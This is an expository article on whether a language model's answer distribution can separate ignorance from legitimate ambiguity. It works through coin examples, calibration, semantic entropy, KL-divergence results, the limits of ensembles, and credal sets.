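# Can a generative model's sampling distribution express what it does not know?

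## One probability, two kinds of uncertainty

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new text, images or other data by drawing from a probability distribution. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, work this way. When a language model spreads its probability over many answers to a question, it may not have learned enough to pick among them, or the question may have many right answers and the model may have learned them all. Anyone relying on the answer would want to know which is the case. This problem is older than language models and arises even with coin tosses.

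Suppose a forecaster has two coins. Years of testing have shown that one is fair. The other lands on one side 90% of the time, but the forecaster does not know which side. The forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. For the lopsided coin, the chance of heads is 90% if it favours heads and 10% if it favours tails. The forecaster has no reason to think either is more likely, so the probability is the average, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

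The forecaster gives the same probability for both coins, but from different states of knowledge. A practice toss shows the difference. If the fair coin lands heads, the forecast for its next toss stays at 50%. If the lopsided coin lands heads, there is now a 90% chance that it favours heads, and the forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A gambler should therefore pay nothing to watch a practice toss of the fair coin, but a reasonable sum to watch one of the lopsided coin.

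The two kinds of uncertainty are usually called aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the process itself, which more information cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each meaning 50%, as with the sides of a fair coin, but could find the answer in a dictionary. The fair coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric. The lopsided coin has both kinds, because a forecaster who learned which side it favours would still be surprised one time in ten. Some writers conclude that a single probability is unsuited to representing ignorance, and *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent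 Uncertainty* proposes a set of distributions (a credal set) for a coin of unknown bias.

The line between the two kinds is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that what counts as "reducible" can be unclear, because giving a learning program one more measurement of each object may separate two classes that used to overlap and so remove uncertainty that looked permanent. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) counts "Who won the championship in 2024?" as a case of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of sporting knowledge settles which championship the user meant, though the user could easily say. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) sets such cases aside and studies questions that have several right answers however carefully they are phrased, such as which medication to take for type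 2 diabetes. A workable convention is to take the question as the user typed it and call uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain even with full knowledge of the world. Both examples are then aleatoric, though they call for different responses.

The distinction matters in practice when people can decline to act or find out more, as users of a language model usually can. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue it doesn't matter, and they are right about a person who must bet on the next toss right now, who should treat the two coins alike. Nahum and colleagues recommend a clarifying question when the input is ambiguous, and hedging or a search tool when the model lacks knowledge. If the user asked for an animal that lives in the desert, the model should name one without asking or hedging.

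### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does not store a list of whole answers with their probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a hypothetical model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at probability 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution, repeating these steps until the answer ends. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

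The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. This product shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.12, but this does not mean 12% confidence in its content. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give this as one reason older methods do not carry over directly. An image classifier has one distribution over a fixed list of labels, while a language model has a new distribution at every step and an open-ended space of outputs.

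The operator also has a say in how spread out the draws are. A model first computes a score s(w) for each token w, and a setting called the temperature, T, governs how scores become probabilities. The formula, which a University of Washington lecture on language models presents as the control on the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the next token, is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. At T = 1 the program samples from the distribution that the model learned. At T = 0.5, "all" in the example above rises from 44% to 58%, and at T = 2 it falls to 35%. As T approaches zero the program picks the top token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. They can also cut off the unlikely tail, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. None of these settings changes what the model has learned. The sampling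 distribution, meaning the probabilities from which the output actually comes, therefore depends partly on a dial, and anyone who reports a spread should report the temperature with it.

One answer can have many wordings, so getting from token sequences to answers takes a further step. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. Say a model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "typewriter" 0.45. The most likely string is "typewriter", but the most likely answer is a computer, because its two wordings add up to 0.55. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. Adding up the probabilities of outputs with the same meaning gives the answer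 distribution, written p.

Judging p requires a reference distribution p* that gives the correct probabilities. For a question with one right answer, p* assigns that answer probability 1. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", Tomov and colleagues set p* at 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, based on how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. This standard is debatable. They concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach such frequencies given unlimited data, and one could reasonably hold that a model that always answers "oxygen" has made no mistake.

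The stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities are estimates of how text of that kind continues. The chatbots that most people use have also gone through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into instruction tuning on example requests and responses, alignment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Much of this training rewards outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, and a model's outputs can do this even if its probabilities don't match any frequency.

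### Entropy, calibration and the calibrated ignoramus

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A distribution with all its probability on one answer has zero entropy, a coin with a 90% chance of heads has 0.33 nats, and a fair coin has log 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that knows the fire triangle and is asked to name one part of it may answer heat, fuel or oxygen with a probability of about a third each, which gives 1.1 nats. Its entropy is then higher than that of a model guessing blindly between the two answers to a yes-or-no question.

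For the lopsided coin whose favoured side is unknown, the forecast is 50% and the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for the fair coin. If the forecaster learned the favoured side, the entropy would drop to 0.33 nats. The difference of about 0.37 nats is one measure of the forecaster's ignorance, though rival definitions exist. Calculating this difference requires the 90% figure, which the forecast does not include.

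A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that claims given 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier findings that when the model gives option A a 30% probability, A is right in about 30% of cases.

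A calibrated model doesn't necessarily know what it doesn't know. Consider a forecaster with a box of 1,000 lopsided coins, half of which have a 90% chance of landing heads and half a 10% chance, who says "50%" for every one. If each coin gets one toss, about 500 will land heads (450 from the first half and 50 from the second), so the forecasts are calibrated. Yet the forecaster has learned nothing about any individual coin. A colleague who can see which way each coin leans would say 90% or 10%, and those forecasts would be equally well calibrated and far more useful to a gambler.

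*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains why this happens. Calibration only requires a prediction to match the average over all the cases the model lumps together, and those cases can have opposite true probabilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a model looks at an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous enough to leave any doctor unsure, or it may be clear, but the model can't tell the clear cases that need a cast from the clear cases that don't. If half of such patients end up in a cast, the forecast is calibrated either way. A hospital would want a second opinion if the scan is clear, but it can't use calibration to determine whether it is.

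### Three signals and two claims about them

People can use three main signals to judge how far to trust a model's answer. The first is token probabilities, which the model computes as it writes. The second is variation among samples, measured by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, for example by grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups (semantic entropy). The third is stated confidence, which the model gives as a number or a phrase like "I am not sure" when asked how sure it is.

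Token probabilities, variation among samples and stated confidence each have an obvious weakness. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" with 5% on "Finland", and "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes". The low probability signals an error in the first sentence, since Vänern is in Sweden, but in the second it reflects only that "landscapes" or "cities" would have fit as well. Samples vary for the same two reasons. Stated confidence is itself generated text. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a model that made up facts about a possibly fictional person and, when asked about its confidence, apologised and made up more.

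Researchers make two claims about these signals that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that a signal tends to show more uncertainty when the model is wrong than when it is right. The strong claim is that a signal reflects only the model's lack of knowledge, so it stays low when the model knows that many answers are correct and rises when the model lacks knowledge, however many correct answers there are. A signal that met the strong claim would distinguish the fair coin from the lopsided one.

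Even the weak claim can be true without being very useful. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Mean semantic entropy was higher for incorrect answers (0.115 nats) than for correct ones (0.060 nats). But given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, entropy ranks the wrong one as more uncertain only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which all five samples give the same wrong answer and the entropy is zero. It reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong, and concludes that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. That conclusion seems too strong, since semantic entropy tracks ignorance rather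 well on ordinary trivia questions with one right answer.

The strong claim has a problem with questions that have several good answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) consider a question with N equally good answers and a model that knows all of them. The model gives each answer probability 1/N, so the usual uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of that probability, is log N. With ten good answers the score is 2.3 nats, even though the model knows them all. To test how much this matters, they wrote 539 sets of matched questions on the same topics. Each set has one question with a single answer, one that accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer. The three open models they tested answered the several-answer version correctly more often (70.5–76.6%) than the single-answer version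 (64.7–69.0%). Yet the uncertainty scores agreed best with answer quality on the single-answer version.

Kang and colleagues illustrate how easy it is to move from the weak claim to the strong one. They link hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content, to epistemic uncertainty, but then describe the standard detector as a threshold on predictive uncertainty, which is the total of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Using the total does no harm when each question has one right answer, because the aleatoric part is zero and any spread in the answer distribution is due to ignorance. Nearly all evaluations have used such questions, according to Tomov and colleagues, so good results on them support the weak claim but leave the strong one untested.

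Tomov and colleagues therefore ran the missing test. They measured how far each model's answer distribution was from p*, and how often a signal ranked two questions correctly by that distance, where guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on single-answer trivia, but 0.55 on MAQA and 0.66 on AmbigQA, two sets of questions with several right answers. On the questions whose right answers were most evenly spread, many of the signals were higher when the model was closer to p*, the opposite of what they should indicate.

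## What the distribution over answers can and cannot determine

Tomov and colleagues attribute the low scores on questions with several right answers to a lack of information in the answer distribution p, which does not determine how ignorant the model is. Designing better signals from p would therefore not fix the problem. Proving this requires a numerical definition of ignorance, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

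### Three ways to put a number on ignorance

Tomov and colleagues compare p with the reference distribution p*. They start from the cross-entropy, −Σ p*(y) log p(y). This is the average penalty if correct answers turn up with the frequencies in p* and the model pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each one. The penalty splits exactly into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

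The entropy H(p*) would remain even if the model were perfect, so it is the aleatoric part. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p*(y) log(p*(y)/p(y)), is zero only when p equals p*, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic part. If a coin has a 90% chance of heads and the forecast is 50%, the penalty is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.368 is divergence.

Divergence measures mismatch with a reference distribution, so a model can diverge without giving any wrong answers. For example, a model that names "oxygen" as a part of the fire triangle 90% of the time, and "heat" and "fuel" 5% each, is always correct, but its divergence from the Wikipedia-based reference is 1.06 nats.

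Mutual information, the most common alternative, needs no reference distribution. It applies to a forecaster who holds several hypotheses θ, such as possible settings of a model's parameters, and averages their forecasts into one forecast p̄. The mutual information between the hypothesis and the answer is

H(p̄) − average of H(p_θ),

the amount by which the forecaster expects entropy to fall if someone reveals the right hypothesis. For the coin that leans 90% one way or the other, this is also 0.37 nats. The match is no accident, because mutual information equals the divergence that the forecaster expects to have, averaged over the hypotheses.

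Mutual information and divergence from the true chances differ when the forecaster's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the forecaster is 99% sure that the coin favours heads, but it actually favours tails. The forecast for heads is 89%. Mutual information, which measures the doubt the forecaster has, is only 0.02 nats because the forecaster expects to learn almost nothing. The divergence, which measures the doubt the forecaster should have had, is 1.69 nats.

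Even measures that look only at the forecaster's beliefs disagree. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show how much they can disagree, using a forecaster who has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. One school measures ignorance by mutual information, which here is log 2, the highest value possible with two outcomes. Another counts the hypotheses that remain, and because there are only two, it rates the forecaster as close to full knowledge. A third measures how far a case lies from the training data, so it can't be applied without that data.

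Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the one based on mutual information. The proof uses two sites and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Measurements at the first site are fair coin flips independent of the bit, while a measurement at the second site equals the bit. All the training data come from the first site, and the task is to predict a measurement at the second. The mutual information is log 2 however much data the first site supplies. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the mutual-information definition and none of it is by the textbook definition, although a single measurement at the second site would remove it.

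Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how data can be obtained, and distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would reduce from ignorance that requires a different kind of data. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) calls uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it. By that definition, uncertainty about the answer to "Who won the championship in 2024?" is epistemic for a chatbot that can ask which championship the user means, and aleatoric for one that can't.

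Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would drop the two-way split, because researchers use its two words for more than two quantities. They begin with a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing the truth z, and will suffer a loss ℓ(a, z). Their uncertainty is the loss they expect from the action that looks best to them:

h(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)].

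The expected loss of the best action, h, is the variance when the action is a point estimate under squared error, and the entropy when the action is a probability forecast under logarithmic loss. The reducible part of h is the amount it is expected to fall as the forecaster receives unlimited data, which depends on where the data come from and how the forecaster learns from them. Mutual information is at best an estimate of this fall, and a poor one when there is little data.

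In this account, comparing p with a reference distribution p* measures performance, not uncertainty. The comparison gives the extra loss from acting on p when p* is correct, which equals KL(p*‖p) under the logarithmic penalty. The dispute with Tomov and colleagues here is therefore about what to call the divergence, not its value.

The decision-theoretic account handles the fire triangle more sensibly, because a user who is happy with any correct part loses nothing if the model always says "oxygen". But applying this standard requires knowing which answers the model takes to be correct, and p shows only how often the model produces each answer.

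### What should p* be for a language model?

Divergence is the natural measure for deciding whether to trust an answer, because it compares the model with something outside it. Using it requires choosing p*, for which there are several candidates.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers read the same model output in two ways. Some treat it as the model's confidence and check its calibration, while others treat it as a forecast of how people would label the item, so that 0.9 means nine in ten annotators would pick that label. A uniform distribution over labels can therefore mean either that the prediction should not be trusted or that people are evenly divided. Baan and colleagues recommend using the distribution only for human disagreement and representing the model's own errors separately.

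*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict concepts from an input, adopts the human standard. It defines p* as the distribution that infinitely many competent annotators would produce. This works well when the label is a matter of interpretation. But if the annotators were asked to name one part of the fire triangle, p* would reflect which part comes to mind first, which has little to do with what they know about fire.

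For a model trained on text, what people write can also differ from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates text should say "heads" as often as writers do in such contexts, which may not be 70%. A model asked to predict the toss and scored on accuracy should say "heads" every time. Only a model meant to reproduce the chances of the event should say it 70% of the time. As an example of text differing from the world, the paper cites an earlier finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, since writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

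The choice of reference distribution can completely change the verdict. Suppose a model knows the coin's bias exactly and answers "heads" with probability 0.99 because heads is the best guess. Its divergence from the chances of the event is 0.78 nats, although it lacks no knowledge about the coin. Conversely, a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may have zero divergence from the distribution of text and still be badly wrong about the world. Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in words instead of reading it off the token probabilities.

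### The same answers, with and without ignorance

The main result of Tomov and colleagues holds for any p*, and its proof takes only a few lines. It concerns an observer who knows p perfectly and wants to work out KL(p*‖p) from p.

Let p be any distribution over K possible answers. If the reference distribution is p itself, the divergence is zero and the model has no ignorance. If instead only one answer is right, and it is the one to which p gives the least probability, p_min, the divergence is −log p_min. This is at least log K, because the smallest of K probabilities that add up to 1 can't be more than 1/K. The observer sees the same p in both cases, so no score computed from p, including its entropy and its highest probability, can distinguish them.

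A model might answer the fire triangle question with heat, fuel and oxygen in the proportions p = (0.35, 0.36, 0.29). If all three answers are right and p* has the same proportions, the model's ignorance is zero. If a different question produced the same p but only the third answer was right, the ignorance would be −log 0.29, or 1.24 nats. If the first two answers were right and equally likely under p*, and the third was wrong, it would be 0.34 nats. Depending on p*, the ignorance can take any value from 0 to 1.24 nats, while the entropy of p is 1.09 nats in every case.

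Low entropy does not by itself guarantee low ignorance, because the divergence has a wider possible range when the model is confident. If p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence can be anything from 0 to 4.6 nats, because the right answer may be one to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.01. A uniform distribution over three answers gives the narrowest possible range, from 0 to 1.1 nats.

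Taking more samples from the model does not narrow the range for the ignorance, which stays at 0 to 1.24 nats. More samples only make the estimate of p more precise. With 30 sampled answers, the estimate of the 0.35 for heat has a standard error of about 0.09, and with 10,000 it falls to 0.005. Because the samples come from the model, once the model and the question are fixed, a given set of samples is exactly as likely whether p* equals p or puts all its probability on oxygen, so the samples give no reason to favour either. A practice toss of a lopsided coin, by contrast, is informative about the coin because the coin produces it.

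The result shows that p doesn't determine ignorance, but signals computed from p may still be useful. Their usefulness depends on which reference distributions go with which p in practice, which the proof doesn't address. If nearly all the questions in some application have one right answer, for example, p* will rarely equal a spread-out p.

### Why the signals work when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues also prove two theorems for questions with exactly one right answer, which explain why semantic entropy does well on ordinary trivia. For these questions, the reference distribution has zero entropy and the divergence reduces to −log p(y*), where y* is the right answer, so the model's ignorance depends only on how much probability it gives to y*.

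High entropy now guarantees some ignorance. A distribution with high entropy can't give a large probability to any answer, and that includes the right one. If the entropy is at least δ, let α be the largest probability that any single answer could have. The ignorance must then be at least −log α. To find α, one puts probability α on one answer, spreads the rest evenly over the other K − 1, and solves

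−α log α − (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ.

For a yes-or-no question with an entropy of 0.5 nats, α is 0.80 and the ignorance is at least 0.22 nats. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 1.79 nats, α is 0.5 and the ignorance is at least 0.69 nats. For the distribution (0.35, 0.36, 0.29), the ignorance can be anywhere from 0 to 1.24 nats. Learning that only one answer is right raises the lower limit to 1.02 nats.

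Low entropy makes ignorance unlikely but can't rule it out, since a model may be confidently wrong. The second theorem limits how often this can happen. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ (for δ no greater than log 2), and let L be the model's average loss, meaning the average of −log p(y*) over questions. Then, among the questions with entropy at most δ, the share with ignorance no greater than −log γ is at least

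1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × share of questions with entropy at most δ).

Suppose, for illustration, that on 80% of questions the entropy is below 0.325 nats, so the top answer has a probability of at least 90%. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 10%, and the loss is at least 2.3 nats. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 nats, such mistakes can occur on at most 13% of all questions, or 16% of the confident ones. At least 84% of the confident answers must then be right. With an average loss of 1 nat, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, and at 2 nats the bound guarantees nothing.

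So the guarantee depends on the average loss, which p does not provide. Someone has to measure it on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. A model that has learned popular misconceptions has a high loss on questions about them, so the theorem guarantees little there, and the weak result for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA is unsurprising.

Neither theorem holds when a question may have several right answers. A flat p might perfectly match a flat p*, so high entropy no longer implies ignorance. Low entropy may be a defect, as with the model that nearly always outputs "oxygen". Even a perfect model can't achieve a small average loss, because cross-entropy can't fall below H(p*), which averages 1.11 nats on the MAQA questions.

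If an observer knew how many right answers a question had and how likely each was, they could still measure the model's ignorance. Tomov and colleagues point out that if p* is known to be uniform, the ignorance can be calculated exactly from p, as −log K − (1/K) Σ log p(y). Entropy would still be informative in that case, but low entropy would be a sign of ignorance. For three equally good answers, the confident distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has 1.98 nats of ignorance and the flat one has none. The observer can't interpret entropy this way across a mixture of questions with unknown amounts of ambiguity, because the same entropy can indicate knowledge on one question and ignorance on another.

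### Why a committee of models does not solve the problem

One natural response is to train an ensemble, meaning several models for the same task, and use the mutual information between the choice of model and the answer as an estimate of ignorance. The uncertainty is supposed to be aleatoric if every model spreads its probability over the answers in the same way, and epistemic if each model puts nearly all its probability on a different answer.

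When exactly one answer is right, high mutual information implies ignorance, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged forecast, and high entropy implies ignorance. This inference fails when several answers are right. Suppose three models each assign probability 1 to a different part of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen). The mutual information is log 3, the maximum for three answers. But the averaged forecast gives each part probability 1/3, and if p* does too, the divergence between them is zero.

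Tomov and colleagues regard this as a failure of mutual information. A defender could reply that none of the three models captures the whole triangle, so the ensemble reflects a lack of knowledge that the average conceals. The example proves that mutual information doesn't track divergence, but how much that matters depends on which of the two one wants to measure.

A more serious problem is that mutual information misses errors that all members of an ensemble share. If three models have learned the same misconception, they agree, and the mutual information is zero. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, observe that an ensemble can measure disagreement only among the hypotheses it contains, so it can't detect that a better one is missing. Its mutual information also can't exceed log M for M members, or 1.61 nats for five, however strange the input. They trained five image classifiers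 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and mixed photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes, into the test. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers.

Young's more basic objection is that disagreement among trained networks depends on how they were trained. One experiment in effect gives networks the lopsided coin, with data that never reveal which side it favours. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats. An ideal ensemble would contain some members that forecast 90% and others that forecast 10%. But a 50% forecast has the lowest expected loss, so training pushes every member towards it. In ensembles of eight small networks, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. By then the members had all learned the correct forecast, so their disagreement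 no longer revealed their ignorance of which side the coin favoured.

Young shows the opposite problem in linear models with more parameters than data points. The data don't determine some directions of the parameter space, and each ensemble member keeps its random starting values in those directions. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, where α is the scale of the starting values and τ is the real spread of the unknown parameters. Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data are the same. Large language models fit neither case exactly, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two.

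Kirchhof and colleagues cite a large benchmark of image classifiers in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, so the two carried almost the same information. A model also cannot, in general, flag its own bias by reporting a spread around its forecast. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that a properly calibrated spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the average forecast already gives.

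### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that the observer sees only p, for one question at a time, and knows nothing about p*. It also assumes a fixed list of answers, correctly grouped by meaning. To call all of the divergence epistemic, Tomov and colleagues further assume that the model is flexible enough to represent p*, so that better training could in principle close the gap. Removing any one of the limits on what the observer knows makes it possible to avoid the result.

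The easiest way to interpret a spread of answers is to use what is already known about the question. A company whose chatbot looks up order numbers knows that each query has one right answer, so it can use the single-answer theorems. When the wording may be ambiguous, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest measuring how much the entropy of the answers falls, on average, after a clarification is added to the prompt. A large fall suggests that the request was ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the answers given after the clarification are correct, because they still come from the model.

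Another way is to examine the model's internal states, the numbers passed between its layers, from which it computes p. The proof does not cover these states, which may differ between two questions even when p is the same. Tomov and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to predict the divergence from the internal states of six models. On ambiguous questions, the probes ranked pairs correctly only 56–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had just 468 questions in one set and 2,553 in the other, so the information may be there in a form that simple probes could not detect. Training a probe also requires questions for which p* is already known.

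The remaining way is to ask for predictions about several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents who both give the next toss of a coin a one-third chance of tails. One thinks that the tosses are independent. The other thinks that the coin always lands the same way, but doesn't know which way. The first agent's probability for five tails in a row is 1 in 243, and the second's is 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to image labels. If seeing one label for an image would change the model's forecast for a second label of the same image, at least part of the model's uncertainty can be reduced by learning and is therefore epistemic.

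A joint prediction is different from a pair of samples. When a program asks a language model the same question in two separate conversations, the answers are independent, so the probability of getting "heads" both times is p(heads)², whatever the model has learned about the coin. To make a joint prediction, the model has to forecast the second outcome assuming that the first really happened. For the coin that leans 90% one way or the other, the probability of two heads should be 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. Training a model only to forecast single tosses doesn't reward it for getting that probability right.

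## Representing ignorance with one probability or with a set of them

A forecaster can express the difference between the lopsided coin and the fair one with ordinary probabilities, by forecasting two tosses together. But the forecast for the lopsided coin assumes that it is equally likely to favour either side, and the forecaster has no evidence for or against this. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether someone in that position should have a precise probability. If so, the forecaster can convey ignorance with additional precise probabilities, such as those for several tosses together; otherwise, a different kind of answer is needed, such as a range of probabilities.

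### The weight of evidence and Ellsberg's urn

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that new evidence may make a conclusion more or less probable, but it always increases the "weight" of the argument because the conclusion then has more to rest on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how the philosopher James Joyce later contrasted the weight of evidence with its balance. If one coin has landed heads about 50 times in 100 and nobody has ever tossed another, the evidence is evenly balanced for both, but only the first has any weight behind it. A probability of 50% reflects the balance of the evidence but not its weight. Keynes also held that some pairs of probabilities can't be ranked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts.

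Weight seems to affect what people choose. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow the standard axioms of rational choice. In the best known, an urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws a marble, people choose between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is blue, and many prefer red. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is blue or yellow. Many now prefer blue or yellow, because they know exactly 60 marbles win.

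No single probability distribution fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. Preferring red in the first choice requires r > b. Preferring blue or yellow in the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. Yet Ellsberg thought this behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and found that a simple decision rule could describe it.

Someone who judges red and blue equally likely, at one third each, is indifferent between the first two bets, and should prefer blue if its prize rises to $101. Someone who has no view on how many marbles are blue may also have no preference, and may still have none after the prize rises. A person can therefore lack a preference because they have judged the options equal or because they have made no judgement. Ellsberg's typical subject, unlike either of these people, prefers the bet with known odds. To explain this preference, we must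 assume that the subject is somewhat cautious as well as ignorant of how many marbles are blue.

How much the urn example proves is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments have found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are suspicious out of habit, because in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. A model with precise probabilities can reproduce the choices if it includes that suspicion. Even if people do treat unknown odds differently from known ones, that doesn't show that they should.

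### How a credal set works

A credal set contains every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. For the urn, it has one distribution for each possible mix of blue and yellow. They all give red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability of blue is therefore 0, and its upper probability is 2/3. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. Here, the lower probability of "not blue" is 1/3, since at least the 30 red marbles aren't blue, so the upper probability of blue is 2/3.

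The set holds more information than the list of intervals. Blue and yellow each have the interval from 0 to 2/3, but "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 under every distribution in the set. That can't be worked out from the two intervals alone.

The urn choices make sense if people compare the worst case for each bet. A $100 bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on blue is worth between $0 and $67. A bet on red or yellow is worth between $33 and $100, while a bet on blue or yellow is worth $67. Anyone who compares the worst cases will therefore choose red over blue in the first choice, and blue or yellow over red or yellow in the second.

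Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended credal sets from the 1970s on, denied that the set describes a person who has a precise probability but can't quite discern it. Refusing to name a number, he wrote, may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. People's choices about the urn support him, at least if those choices are rational, because no member of the set justifies both of them, as a hidden precise probability would have to.

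Learning works member by member. Joyce compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion and updates it by the usual rules of probability. Take the coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, and let w be the probability that it favours heads. A member's forecast for heads is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.8w. If w runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the forecasts run from 0.3 to 0.7. When the coin lands heads, each w becomes

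0.9w / (0.1 + 0.8w).

The lowest value of w rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the highest from 0.75 to 0.96, so the forecasts for the next toss now range from 0.70 to 0.87. The member that started at w = 0.5 gives 0.82, the same as the precise forecaster.

A common interpretation treats the ends of the interval as betting prices. With forecasts from 0.3 to 0.7, the forecaster would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and would sell such a ticket for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, they would do neither. Someone with a precise probability would accept at least one side of the bet at any price.

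Precise judgements can also produce a credal set. Suppose someone gives rain a 70% chance and a train strike 60%, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability of both could be anywhere from 30% (the smallest possible overlap) to 60%. Picking one number in that range would mean assuming a relationship they have no evidence for.

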